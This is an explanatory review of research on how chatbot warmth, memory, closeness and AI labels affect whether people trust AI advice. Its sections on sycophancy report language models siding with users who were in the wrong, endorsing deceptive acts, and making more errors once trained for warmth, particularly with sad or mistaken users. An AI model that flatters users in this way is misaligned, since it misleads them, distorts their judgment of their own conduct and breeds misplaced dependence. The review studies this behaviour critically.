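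The chatbot's warmth did not detectably change how much people checked its answers, which depended mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. People were also poor at guessing when the chatbot needed checking. Those who thought a question was too hard for it were much less likely to accept its answer, but the difference was about the same for right answers as for wrong ones.

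The effect of warmth may also depend on the stakes. For a student thesis at the University of Washington, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su recruited 227 people to read a chatbot's advice to a woman called Anna about securing her online account or wearing a mask. Supportive wording raised care-based trust, but that trust predicted following the advice only when the risk was low. Competence-based trust was the strongest predictor throughout. This is reassuring if it holds, because it means kindness counts for less when a mistake would be more serious. However, Anna was a student in the low-risk stories and in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk ones, so people may have been responding to her age. They were also reading about someone else's problem, and might weigh sympathy differently if they were frightened themselves.

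### Attributed intelligence and attributed feeling

A chatbot can seem human because it reasons well or because it seems to have feelings. Psychologists have found that people judge these two qualities separately. Someone might think a baby has strong feelings but little ability to plan, and think the reverse of a chatbot. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) investigated which of the two judgments is associated with taking a chatbot's advice.

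In one study, 410 American adults answered 40 questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken an earlier version of the test, so it was about as accurate as the participants themselves (62.5% against 62.7%).

In a separate task, participants rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states, each on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned feeling, such as fear, hope and guilt. About half of the participants did this before the questions and half after them. At the end, everyone rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the countries task and in general.

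Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for feeling. Those who credited it with more intelligence took its advice more often (p < 0.001), but in the same analysis, those who credited it with more feeling took its advice less often (p = 0.042). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased, which would make it a poor source of facts.

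People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of it (−0.10). The researchers had planned to test 200 people but tested more because the first results were inconclusive. This makes ordinary p-values less reliable, so they also compared how well competing hypotheses predicted the data. The results were about 50 times more probable if attributed consciousness and advice-taking were unrelated than if they were positively related. There was no good evidence of a negative relation.

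Perceived intelligence and perceived feeling were related to advice-taking in opposite directions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people trust a system more the more human it seems, since both are human qualities. A human-like cue could therefore raise reliance, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which quality it suggests. If a cue suggests both, the two effects might cancel out, which could explain some of the null results in Abramson and colleagues' review. Colombatto and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result on consciousness, because people's ratings of consciousness correlated with their ratings of feeling and, less strongly, of intelligence.

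People also seem able to find a machine useful without crediting it with much of a mind. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people's practical behaviour towards artificial agents can resemble their behaviour towards other people, but that they feel less moral concern for agents and attribute basic social qualities to them less strongly. The first finding gives CASA some support, but the second shows that the social response is incomplete.

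However, the study of 410 people was correlational. The researchers did not vary how intelligent ChatGPT seemed, so they cannot show that attributing intelligence to it caused people to take its advice. Someone who has had good results from ChatGPT may both think it intelligent and follow its advice. Likewise, people who know little about how chatbots work may be both more inclined to attribute feelings to them and more nervous about relying on them. The order of the two tasks made little difference to the ratings, which suggests that taking the advice did not change people's views of ChatGPT's mind, but this doesn't rule out either explanation.

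The task may matter as well. An adviser doesn't need to feel hope or guilt to estimate the population of Colombia, but a user who wants advice about her marriage might prefer one that seems to understand what jealousy feels like. Colombatto and colleagues expect it to matter more in such cases whether the adviser seems to have feelings.

The intelligence participants attributed to ChatGPT predicted how often they took its advice, but as a group they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. They switched to ChatGPT's choice in 58% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%. These averages imply that they switched about 60% of the time when the advice was right and 57% when it was wrong.

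### Agreement and flattery

Agreement is a different kind of cue because it involves what the chatbot says as well as how it says it. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by accepting their false claims or approving of their conduct.

Agreement is useful evidence when an adviser reaches a view independently. Suppose a woman is right about who was at fault in 60 of 100 quarrels, and a friend who judges each quarrel independently is right in 80. They will both be right in 48 quarrels and both wrong in 8. When the friend agrees with her, the chance that she is right is 48 ÷ 56, or 86%. A chatbot that always agrees with her leaves the chance at 60%. If she gives its agreement the same weight as her friend's, she will overestimate her chance of being right by 26 percentage points.

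A user who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may come to think too highly of it if it always takes her side. She can't look up who was to blame, so she can only check the chatbot's answer against her own opinion, and it will seem right every time.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common such approval is. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but on average the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The models also approved of 47% of the actions in another set of statements, describing acts such as deception, irresponsibility and self-harm.

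In the first of two experiments, 804 people read one of these conflicts and imagined themselves as the writer. They then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an AI set up to be either sycophantic or not.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI (on scales from 1 to 7) | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
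|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The first experiment varied whether the reply sounded human or machine-like. The effects of sycophancy held in both styles, so people seem to respond to approval even when it sounds machine-like.

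This is some of the strongest evidence that a social cue changes more than trust ratings, because the advice altered how people judged their own conduct. But Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise or make amends, and did not check whether participants later did so. It is also unclear whether flattery raised trust or criticism lowered it, because the first experiment compared flattering replies with ones that sided against the user. A third group given non-committal replies would have helped to separate the two effects.

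The first experiment shows more clearly than the second whether the extra trust was over-trust. The forum's verdict provided a standard for the imagined conflicts, although it is only the opinion of one online community. The conflicts from participants' own lives had no such standard, and some participants may have been in the right.

Cheng and colleagues warn that people's preference for sycophantic replies gives developers a reason to produce more of them. Training on users' ratings can reward flattery, much as it can reward unjustified confidence.

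### When developers train a model to be warm

Experiments on users usually make answers warmer without changing their accuracy. This isolates the effect of warmth on the user, but assumes that developers can change a model's manner without affecting anything else. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested that assumption on five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o.

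Researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with chatbots and had each rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. Then they trained five models to imitate the new versions. To check that this had worked, they used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate whether each text was more likely to follow the words "The friend said" or "The stranger said". After training, all five models wrote more like a friend.

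The models also made more mistakes. The share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. Ibrahim and colleagues report a rise of 10 to 30 points in their abstract, but the average across models and tests was 7.4. This is still a large increase for models whose error rates started between 4% and 35%.

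The gap depended on what else the user's message contained:

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 6.8 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models' reliability fell furthest below that of the originals when a user was sad or already mistaken. Sad people may also be the most comforted by a warm reply.

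Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in error rates. Together, these checks are good evidence that the warmth itself caused the additional errors.

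The reason warmth training increases errors is less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model trained on human writing may have learned to associate warmth with evasion, so that training it to be warm also makes it more evasive. When the researchers instructed two models to be warm, without further training, errors also tended to rise, though less consistently. This fits the explanation, since instructions can only draw on associations the model already has.

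The experiment shows that training for warmth alone can make a model less accurate, but not that every warm chatbot must be less accurate. The five models date from 2024, and developers can shape a model's character in ways other than having it imitate rewritten replies. They could also reward accuracy while training for warmth, which might reduce or prevent the loss.

No users took part in it either, so estimating its effect on over-trust requires other evidence. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its users accept 10 of the wrong ones. If warmth doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer, as in *The Decision to Verify*, they would accept about 13. If training for warmth also raised the number of wrong answers from 20 to 27, they would accept about 18. These figures are rough because they combine uncertain estimates from different models and questions. But they suggest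 that experiments which hold accuracy fixed could miss more than half of the harm from warmth.

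## How a feeling of closeness forms and what the system has behind it

A friendly tone can make a user readier to accept a single answer. Over weeks or months, some users also come to feel that they have a close relationship with a chatbot. This feeling depends on tone, but also on what the two seem to have told each other, how well the chatbot follows what the user says, and how much it remembers. Between people, these things are good evidence that someone cares, but a chatbot can produce most of them without caring about the user.

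### How people become close

According to social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, people grow close by gradually revealing more about themselves. They usually begin with facts anyone may know, such as where they work, and reveal their fears and regrets later. When one person discloses something, the other tends to do the same. *Better Data from AI Users*, a field experiment with children and a home robot, gives two reasons: people feel they owe something back, and as they become more intimate they want to say more than they owe.

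Telling someone something personal suggests trust because it is risky. A woman who tells a colleague about her panic attacks gives him the means to hurt her. If he understands what troubles her and doesn't judge her for it, she will probably tell him more. Later he may remember that she has a difficult meeting on Thursday and give up his lunch hour to hear about it. People have limited time and memory, so each of these acts suggests that she matters to him.

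A chatbot can ask questions, respond to the details of an answer and refer to earlier conversations. It can also talk about itself, but any childhood it describes is made up. It takes no personal risk when it discloses something, and it doesn't give up time with anyone else to listen.

Responding well is harder than sounding warm. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 chatbots on conversations with simulated users who reveal more when a reply shows understanding and withdraw when it judges or hurries them. One simulated user is afraid of getting married because she expects to lose control of her life. A chatbot that calls her "sweetheart" and assures her that such nerves are normal sounds kind, but she stops confiding in it. She says more when a reply recognizes that she is afraid of losing control.

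The 28 systems most often failed by offering warm words in place of real support, and those built for role-play ranked near the bottom. Liu and colleagues took the simulated users' rules from theories of closeness, so the results can't confirm those theories. The results do suggest that many chatbots are better at sounding close than at listening in a way that brings people closer.

### Closeness to human and AI partners

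*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026) compared how close people felt to human and AI partners. The researchers adapted a procedure psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. Each of 492 students answered eight questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. Some students got small talk, while others got "deep talk", with questions about their most treasured memory or what they value in a friendship.

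Six real students had written the human partners' answers. Google's PaLM 2, an older language model, had written the rest in the role of six fictional students. At the end, participants showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with the overlap increasing from the first picture to the ninth.

| Questions and label | Human-written answers | AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|
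| Small talk, partner labelled human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk, partner labelled human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk, partner labelled AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The last row is calculated from the published averages. When participants thought they were talking to a person, they felt closer to the AI than to the human partners after deep talk (p = 0.028). They felt closer to the human partners after small talk, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.091). Labeling the partner as an AI lowered average closeness after deep talk from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a person or the AI had written the answers (p = 0.028).

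Participants felt closer to their partner as the exchange went on under both labels, with closeness rising by 1.03 points for the AI label and 1.21 for the human label. More than half of the final gap between the two therefore existed before the eight questions began, when participants knew little more about their partner than a name, an age, a town and a subject of study. Expectations seem to explain much of this gap. Participants also wrote less when they believed their partner was an AI (182 words against 198), which Kleinert and colleagues take as a sign of lower motivation.

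The researchers attribute the AI's advantage in deep talk to self-disclosure, which they measured with a program that counted words about the self, emotions and other people. The AI's answers scored 38.0 and the students' 32.3, and participants felt closer to partners who scored higher (a correlation of 0.24). The explanation is plausible but hard to establish with only 12 partners. The AI's answers all came from one session with one model, so anything else that set them apart, such as a more polished style, could have produced the same correlation. The students had also written quickly, because they were told to spend no more than 90 seconds on each answer.

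Some of the results fit social penetration theory poorly. Overall, deep talk did not make people feel detectably closer than small talk did, and how much participants disclosed about themselves did not clearly predict how close they felt.

All the partners' answers were written before the experiment began, so no partner responded to anything a participant wrote. This matters more for chatbots than the comparison between human and AI partners. Closeness rose by about a point even without any response, including towards human partners who did not know the participant existed. People can evidently feel closer to someone without any mutual relationship, and a chatbot that does respond to them has more ways to produce that feeling than these partners had.

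### Feeling heard

Closeness also depends on whether a person feels understood. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), people described a complicated situation in their own lives and later read a reply written by either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers told them, sometimes falsely, which of the two had written it. About 455 people rated the reply they read from 1 to 7. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, gives averages recalculated from the experiment's open data.

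| | Captured what I said | Feeling heard | Connection to the responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written replies | 5.92 | 5.74 | 4.71 |
| Human-written replies | 5.24 | 5.17 | 4.07 |
| Replies labelled AI | 5.44 | 5.13 | 3.94 |
| Replies labelled human | 5.75 | 5.81 | 4.88 |

The AI wrote better replies by every measure, but labeling a reply as AI lowered every rating, by 0.3 points for whether it captured what the person had said, 0.7 for feeling heard and 0.9 for connection. People can judge from the text alone whether a reply captured what was said, but connection requires somebody to connect with. If people had simply applied to the AI the rules they use for other people, the label should have made little difference to any of the three ratings.

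In ordinary use, people usually know whether they are talking to an AI or a person, so the fairest comparison is between AI replies labelled AI and human replies labelled human. The AI's better writing makes people feel more heard, but the AI label reduces that feeling by nearly the same amount. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) also interpret Yin and colleagues' results as showing that people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate. Average ratings for connection are still about 0.3 points higher for the human replies.

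The human writers talked about their own experiences more often than the AI did, while the AI gave more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions. Emotional support was associated with feeling heard, but practical suggestions were not. This complicates Kleinert's explanation, since the human writers disclosed more but were less successful. Perhaps people welcome personal stories when getting to know a stranger, but want the other person to focus on them when they have a problem.

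In nine studies with 6,282 people, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*) used replies written by an AI and varied only the stated author. People found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when told that a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that a person had used AI to help write a reply also found it less empathic, although nobody had suggested this to them.

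Most people apparently believe that a human can feel with them and an AI can't, and they discount the AI's words accordingly. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) found in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* that this discount is only partial. Participants imagined distressing situations, such as a father's sudden death, and chose each time whether a human or an AI would comfort them. The replies were always labeled truthfully. In the first three studies, people chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead was 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants had written the human replies. It was only about 0.2 points when the human replies, some written by trained crisis responders, had been selected for quality by earlier researchers.

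Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, although they knew it was an AI. Effort is a sign of care in a person because it takes time and energy. GPT-4o can write a thoughtful paragraph in seconds, while each research assistant had to write 40 replies. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.09 more points of feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 more for AI replies. People seem to have treated effort as a sign of care from the AI, as they would from a person, but given it less weight.

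### What lies behind a remembered conversation

These experiments used single replies or a short exchange, but closeness between friends also depends on a shared past. By 2026, the main chatbots could refer to earlier conversations.

In October, Elena tells a chatbot that her father needs heart surgery and that she is frightened. In November, she asks it for a soup recipe for someone with a poor appetite. The reply begins, "Is this for your dad? I hope he's healing well after his operation." Elena is touched, because her brother hasn't asked.

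The model behind the chatbot consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that its developers adjusted in training. Elena's October conversation does not change them. To write each reply, the model processes whatever is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The window contains the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, so the model can refer to the surgery as long as Elena's words remain there. If a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or summarise the older parts.

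When Elena closes the chat, the model retains nothing about her. Information about the surgery remains because other software stores her chats and notes about her. According to OpenAI, an early version of ChatGPT's memory wrote notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that picks out useful information from past chats. Anthropic's Claude works in a similar way. According to Syracuse University, it keeps a running summary of relevant details from each chat instead of saving the whole conversation.

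Background software may tidy the notes about Elena over the following month, but the model does not spend that time wondering about her father. Meanwhile, copies of the model with the same weights answer huge numbers of other people. Elena's conversation with the chatbot takes no time away from them, whereas a friend who listens to her for an hour can't give that hour to anyone else.

In November, the software places the stored details about her in the context window along with her question. The model asks about her father because its training makes it likely to write what a considerate person who knew those facts would write. It writes in the manner of the persona, which comes partly from training and partly from the developer's instructions, and which millions of other users also meet.

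A family doctor does something similar when she reads a patient's file and then asks about his daughter's wedding. He may be glad she asked, and it may help him to talk. But if he saw her read the file, he would not conclude that she had been thinking about the wedding all month. Elena doesn't see the chatbot consult its notes. She can learn something from her brother's failure to ask because people tend to remember what matters to them, while the chatbot's software would have made a note about almost any user's father.

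The same rule can mislead Elena in the other direction. If the chatbot forgot the surgery, she might think it didn't care, when the software had only failed to store or find a note. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 on OpenAI's own measure, so lapses remain fairly common. OpenAI also acknowledges that saved notes become outdated. If Elena's father had died in the meantime and she hadn't told the chatbot, it would have asked the same cheerful question, whereas a friend might have heard the news from someone else.

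Companies' descriptions can encourage users to see all this as a growing acquaintance. Anthropic says memory turns Claude into a "knowledgeable collaborator that builds understanding over time". The notes about a user accumulate, but the model that processes them doesn't learn from her the way a colleague would.

Conversations don't affect the weights, with one exception. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* explains that the company may use people's chats and saved memories to improve its models if they have left a certain setting on. Elena's October conversation could then slightly influence a later model, as one of a vast number of examples, but that model is very unlikely to have anything like a memory of her.

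### Removing the memory or replacing the model

The separate parts become easier to see when one of them changes.

| Change | What Elena would notice | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The company deletes her chats and notes | The chatbot treats her as a stranger | Its manner and general knowledge |
| The company replaces the model and keeps the notes | It asks about her father, perhaps in a different tone | The facts about her |
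| The company rewrites the persona | It remembers the surgery but may sound brisk | The weights and her notes |
| She pastes the notes into another company's chatbot | A system she has never used asks about her father | The facts about her |

Moving notes like this is routine. When Anthropic changed Claude's memory system in 2026, it told users who thought something was missing that they could export their old memory and paste it back in. Much of what makes a chatbot seem to know Elena fits on a page of such notes. Giving a stranger a page of notes would not transfer a friendship, because a friendship also includes what the friend feels and has promised.

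Users can be very upset when an AI companion changes or disappears. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 systematic review, covers several studies of the companion app Replika. Researchers who interviewed 25 users in Norway found that updates and technical faults could destroy people's trust and make the companion seem like someone else. Some users grieved and gave up the relationship. A Spanish study of a Replika forum with more than 70,000 members found grief and helplessness after accounts disappeared, and people wrote of losing a lifeline. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes similar distress and anger after the company behind Replika removed the app's erotic role-play.

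These accounts come from people who cared enough to be interviewed or to post, so we can't tell from them how common such grief is. They do show one way closeness can lead to misplaced trust. A user may count on a companion to be there next year and to stay much the same, as she would with a friend, even though its continued existence depends on a company's product decisions.

### Advice and secrets

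If felt closeness made people accept more of a chatbot's answers, it would be a direct cause of over-trust. Researchers have barely tested this. Kleinert and colleagues meant to measure trust with a game in which participants could send real money to their partner, but 47.4% sent the maximum. That left too little variation to compare the conditions, so the researchers dropped the game from the analysis. Yin and colleagues included a rating of trust in the responder in their measure of connection, but did not ask anyone to follow advice.

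*The role of socio-emotional attributes in enhancing human-AI collaboration* mentions an experiment in which people were 20% more likely to follow health advice from an AI that expressed empathy. This evidence is second-hand, and it concerns the tone of the advice, which may affect people differently from a relationship of several months. In the student thesis on supportive wording, however, care-based trust predicted following advice only when little was at stake, and people who credited ChatGPT with more feeling took less of its advice on factual questions.

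To test properly whether feeling close to a chatbot makes people trust it more, researchers would need to randomly assign people to spend a few weeks with one that either remembers them and responds to their troubles or handles the same tasks impersonally. Both groups would then get identical advice, some of it wrong. The advice would need to cover personal problems too, because a user who feels close to a chatbot may trust its views on her marriage without trusting its arithmetic any more than before.

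There is slightly more evidence on secrets. After deep talk with a partner they thought was human, Kleinert's participants scored 34.8 for self-disclosure when the answers came from the AI, which itself disclosed more, and 33.3 when they came from a person (p = 0.049). Labelling the partner as AI made no detectable difference to this score. But the score is a count of words such as "I" and "sad", so it doesn't show whether someone revealed a secret or made a trivial complaint. In the large collection of real conversations with AI that Liu and colleagues used to train their simulated users, only about 2% of users' messages were deep disclosures prompted by a good reply, so most people don't seem to confide in a chatbot in most of what they write.

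Reciprocity could make people reveal more than they intended. *Better Data from AI Users* proposed that a child would disclose more to a robot that both talks about itself and draws the child into the conversation. When friends exchange secrets, each has a reason to keep the other's, but a robot's secrets are invented and give the child no such protection.

Whether it is safe to tell a chatbot a secret depends mostly on how the company handles data. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat may not delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. To remove a piece of information completely, a user may have to delete it from saved memories, old chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The company may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A user who confides in a chatbot because it seems discreet is relying on its persona, but the settings are a better guide to what happens to her data.

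### Whether the relationship is empty

The system holds specific and mostly accurate facts about Elena, and they change what it writes. Its persona is also fairly consistent from one chat to the next. Critics of these relationships sometimes say that the depth a user feels has no basis in the system, but they are wrong about Elena's history. A user who says "it knows me" is right in the sense that the system keeps a good record of her.

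The claim is stronger when it concerns commitment. Macrine argues that a chatbot lacks both a body that can be hurt and a living speaker's continuity over time. Stored notes now supply a little of that continuity, but they don't give the chatbot anything to lose. Its survival doesn't depend on Elena's goodwill, and it sacrifices nothing by listening to her. The company does have a stake, because it may lose a subscriber if she leaves. This gives it a reason to keep her talking, but not necessarily to look after her.

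What happens inside the model is more disputed. It could hardly reply so aptly to Elena without processing the fact that she is frightened, but people disagree about whether this counts as understanding. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 scoping review, notes that language models do well on some tests of reasoning about other minds, but that results depend on the test's design and models may be exploiting shortcuts. Whether models feel anything is even harder to test. Wenger and colleagues state flatly that AI has no emotional experience and so cannot share anyone's feelings, while others consider the question unsettled. The answer could affect whether a model has moral status, meaning that its own interests matter morally.

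Even if a model had feelings, its relationship with Elena might not be mutual. It might feel something like concern while writing to her, yet keep nothing afterwards except a line in her notes. Showing that the bond is mutual would therefore require evidence of both inner experience and a lasting attitude towards her in particular.

Wenger and colleagues describe two views of what an AI's empathy means for the user. In one, the empathy is fake and perhaps deceptive, because nothing in the system shares the user's feelings or wants her to suffer less. In the other, what matters is whether she feels cared for and whether the support meets her needs. Some experimental evidence supports the second view. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe a study in which people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. Much of the benefit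 may come from talking itself, as it can from writing in a diary.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* objects to measuring the value of empathy only by the recipient's attitude to its source. A parent's empathy is valuable to a child whatever the child believes about it. The paper uses this example against people who dismiss AI empathy because recipients think less of it, but the example also counts against the view that only the recipient's feelings matter. If a parent's care has value beyond how it makes the child feel, a chatbot that produces the same feeling could still lack something worth having, such as the concern that makes a parent notice when the child stops calling.

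A bond can still be real to one person without being mutual. Psychologists have long studied parasocial relationships, the one-sided ties that people form with presenters and fictional characters. *Loneliness to consumption intention* traces the idea to Horton and Wohl and observes that AI companions extend it by replying to each user personally, which makes the tie feel reciprocal. A widow who enjoys talking to a companion app every evening is less bored and may be less lonely, even if she doesn't believe that the app misses her.

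*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They concluded that people can form personally meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies don't demonstrate true attachment or a distinct addiction. In psychology, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay near them, turns to them in distress, feels confident enough to explore because they are there, and suffers when separated from them. Fondness or frequent use alone doesn't meet this definition.

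The grief of Replika users resembles the last of these, and many people turn to chatbots when they are upset. To show attachment in this sense, a researcher would have to find all four in the same people. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the app. This is good evidence that the users valued the app, but people can feel supported without being attached, and the survey can't show that the app made anyone less lonely. The review is also limited because its authors lost the records of their original search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which they don't present as complete.

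A meaningful bond is not necessarily a good one. Liu and colleagues cite research linking heavier use of AI companions to more loneliness and emotional dependence, but lonely people may use companions more, so it is unclear which causes which. For trust, what a user expects because of the bond matters more in practice. Elena can enjoy being remembered without misjudging the chatbot, but she over-trusts it if she assumes that, because it asked about her father, it must have checked whether the soup is safe with his heart medication.

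## When machine-like interfaces and AI labels lower trust

A pharmacy's drug interaction checker may show only a red code and the words "avoid combination". Unlike a companion chatbot that seems to care, it has no name or personality, asks no questions and remembers nothing about the user. One explanation of under-trust is that such a tool never prompts people to trust it the way they would trust a person, so they ignore correct warnings that they would have followed from a pharmacist.

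This claim is right only if people accept fewer correct answers from a plain system than from a conversational one that gives exactly the same answers, and the missing social cues are the cause. It isn't enough that people like conversational systems better.

### Why someone might ignore a red code

The woman who dismissed her checker's warning may have thought the display looked crude, discounted the warning because it came from a program and not a pharmacist, or stopped paying attention because the checker had flagged so many harmless prescriptions. Each of these would lead to the same mistake, but only the crude display involves missing social cues. Those cues are separate from whether the source is a person or a program, since a pharmacist can send a bare two-word text message and a program can have a pleasant voice.

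An experimenter could separate these causes by changing one at a time. She could reword the warning, tell half the participants that a pharmacist wrote it, or let half of them watch the checker make mistakes first. Most experiments on under-trust have changed the label or shown people mistakes, so they provide little evidence about the effects of interfaces.

### After people see an algorithm fail

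In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In their experiments, participants watched forecasts being made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. One task was to predict business students' performance from their applications. Participants then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's.

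People who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. This is a clear case of under-trust, because their pay depended on accuracy and they chose the less accurate forecaster.

Missing social cues can't explain the result, though, because the model was equally impersonal for everyone. People differed in whether they had watched it work. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. A friendlier algorithm might have kept more of their confidence, but the experiments did not test that.

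In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Participants seem to have wanted some control over the result. The paper also cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, although better-run firms may have been more likely to adopt algorithms.

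A red code and a chatbot are hard to compare because they give the user different amounts of control. She can object to what a chatbot says, add a detail or ask it to think again, but she can only obey or ignore a red code. If she follows the chatbot more often, the reason may be that she has a say rather than that it seems human. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) study how people trade control for better results when they use an algorithm.

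### Advice labelled as AI

The best-known experiments on labels in medicine are in Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. They showed 2,280 people scenarios in which a patient gets medical advice from a digital service. Everyone read the same advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI, a human physician or a physician using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought an AI had been involved.

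The empathy rating resembles what happens with emotional support, where the same words make people feel less heard once they know an AI wrote them. The reliability rating matters more here because the text was identical. But with so many participants, even a small difference would be statistically significant, so significance doesn't show that the label had a large effect.

People rated advice from a physician who used AI below advice from a physician working alone, so the lack of a human can't fully explain their distrust of AI advice. They may have thought that a doctor who consults an AI is less careful or less competent, a belief about quality that has little to do with social cues.

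A lower rating for the same text isn't necessarily a mistake either. Suppose a reader can't check a piece of medical advice, and she believes that doctors' written advice is right 95% of the time and AI advice 85% of the time. If both figures are correct, she should trust the same text less when it carries the AI label, because the label is evidence of how likely the advice is to be right. She under-trusts AI advice only if it is right more often than she thinks. Reis and colleagues' participants gave their ratings when chatbots made more mistakes than they do now, so a drop in trust that was reasonable then could be too large today.

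The wording of a label can also add to distrust. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies of health and financial decisions at the University of Michigan. Participants strongly preferred human experts, especially for health care, where they were also more likely to follow a human expert's recommendation. But the researchers had defined AI as an advanced computer system that could act "without human input or supervision". Many people would hesitate to take medical advice from an unsupervised system, even if it expressed the advice warmly.

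A field experiment gives better evidence that people can be too reluctant to follow AI advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) studied customers of a European savings bank who received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI together with a human banker. Customers followed the advice more when a banker was involved, even though the banker's involvement did not change its quality, so at least one group gave the advice the wrong weight. Customers did not seem to believe that the banker made the advice better, so the researchers think the banker's involvement gave it more emotional appeal.

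That comes close to the idea that people hold back when there is no one to trust. It also fits Reis and colleagues' results, because the bank compared a human working with AI to AI alone, while the medical study compared that combination to a human alone. However, a banker is more than a social cue, because she has a professional duty to her customers and they can complain about her if the advice turns out badly. A name and a friendly voice would not give the AI that duty or give customers someone to complain about.

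### Tasks that seem to need a person

How much people discount a machine depends on the task. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an experiment in which people received information from either an AI or a human. They conformed more to the AI when counting things, but more to the human when saying what an image meant.

The result fits the machine heuristic better than the idea that people distrust AI mainly because it lacks social cues. People who believe that machines are accurate but miss nuance would trust them to count but not to interpret, whereas a lack of social cues should have lowered trust in both tasks. Researchers have found a similar reluctance to let machines make moral decisions, such as how long a prison sentence should be. In medicine, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed in 2019 that patients fear a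 machine will overlook what is unusual about them, a concern they called "uniqueness neglect". A patient with a rare condition might reasonably have this concern even if the machine communicated warmly.

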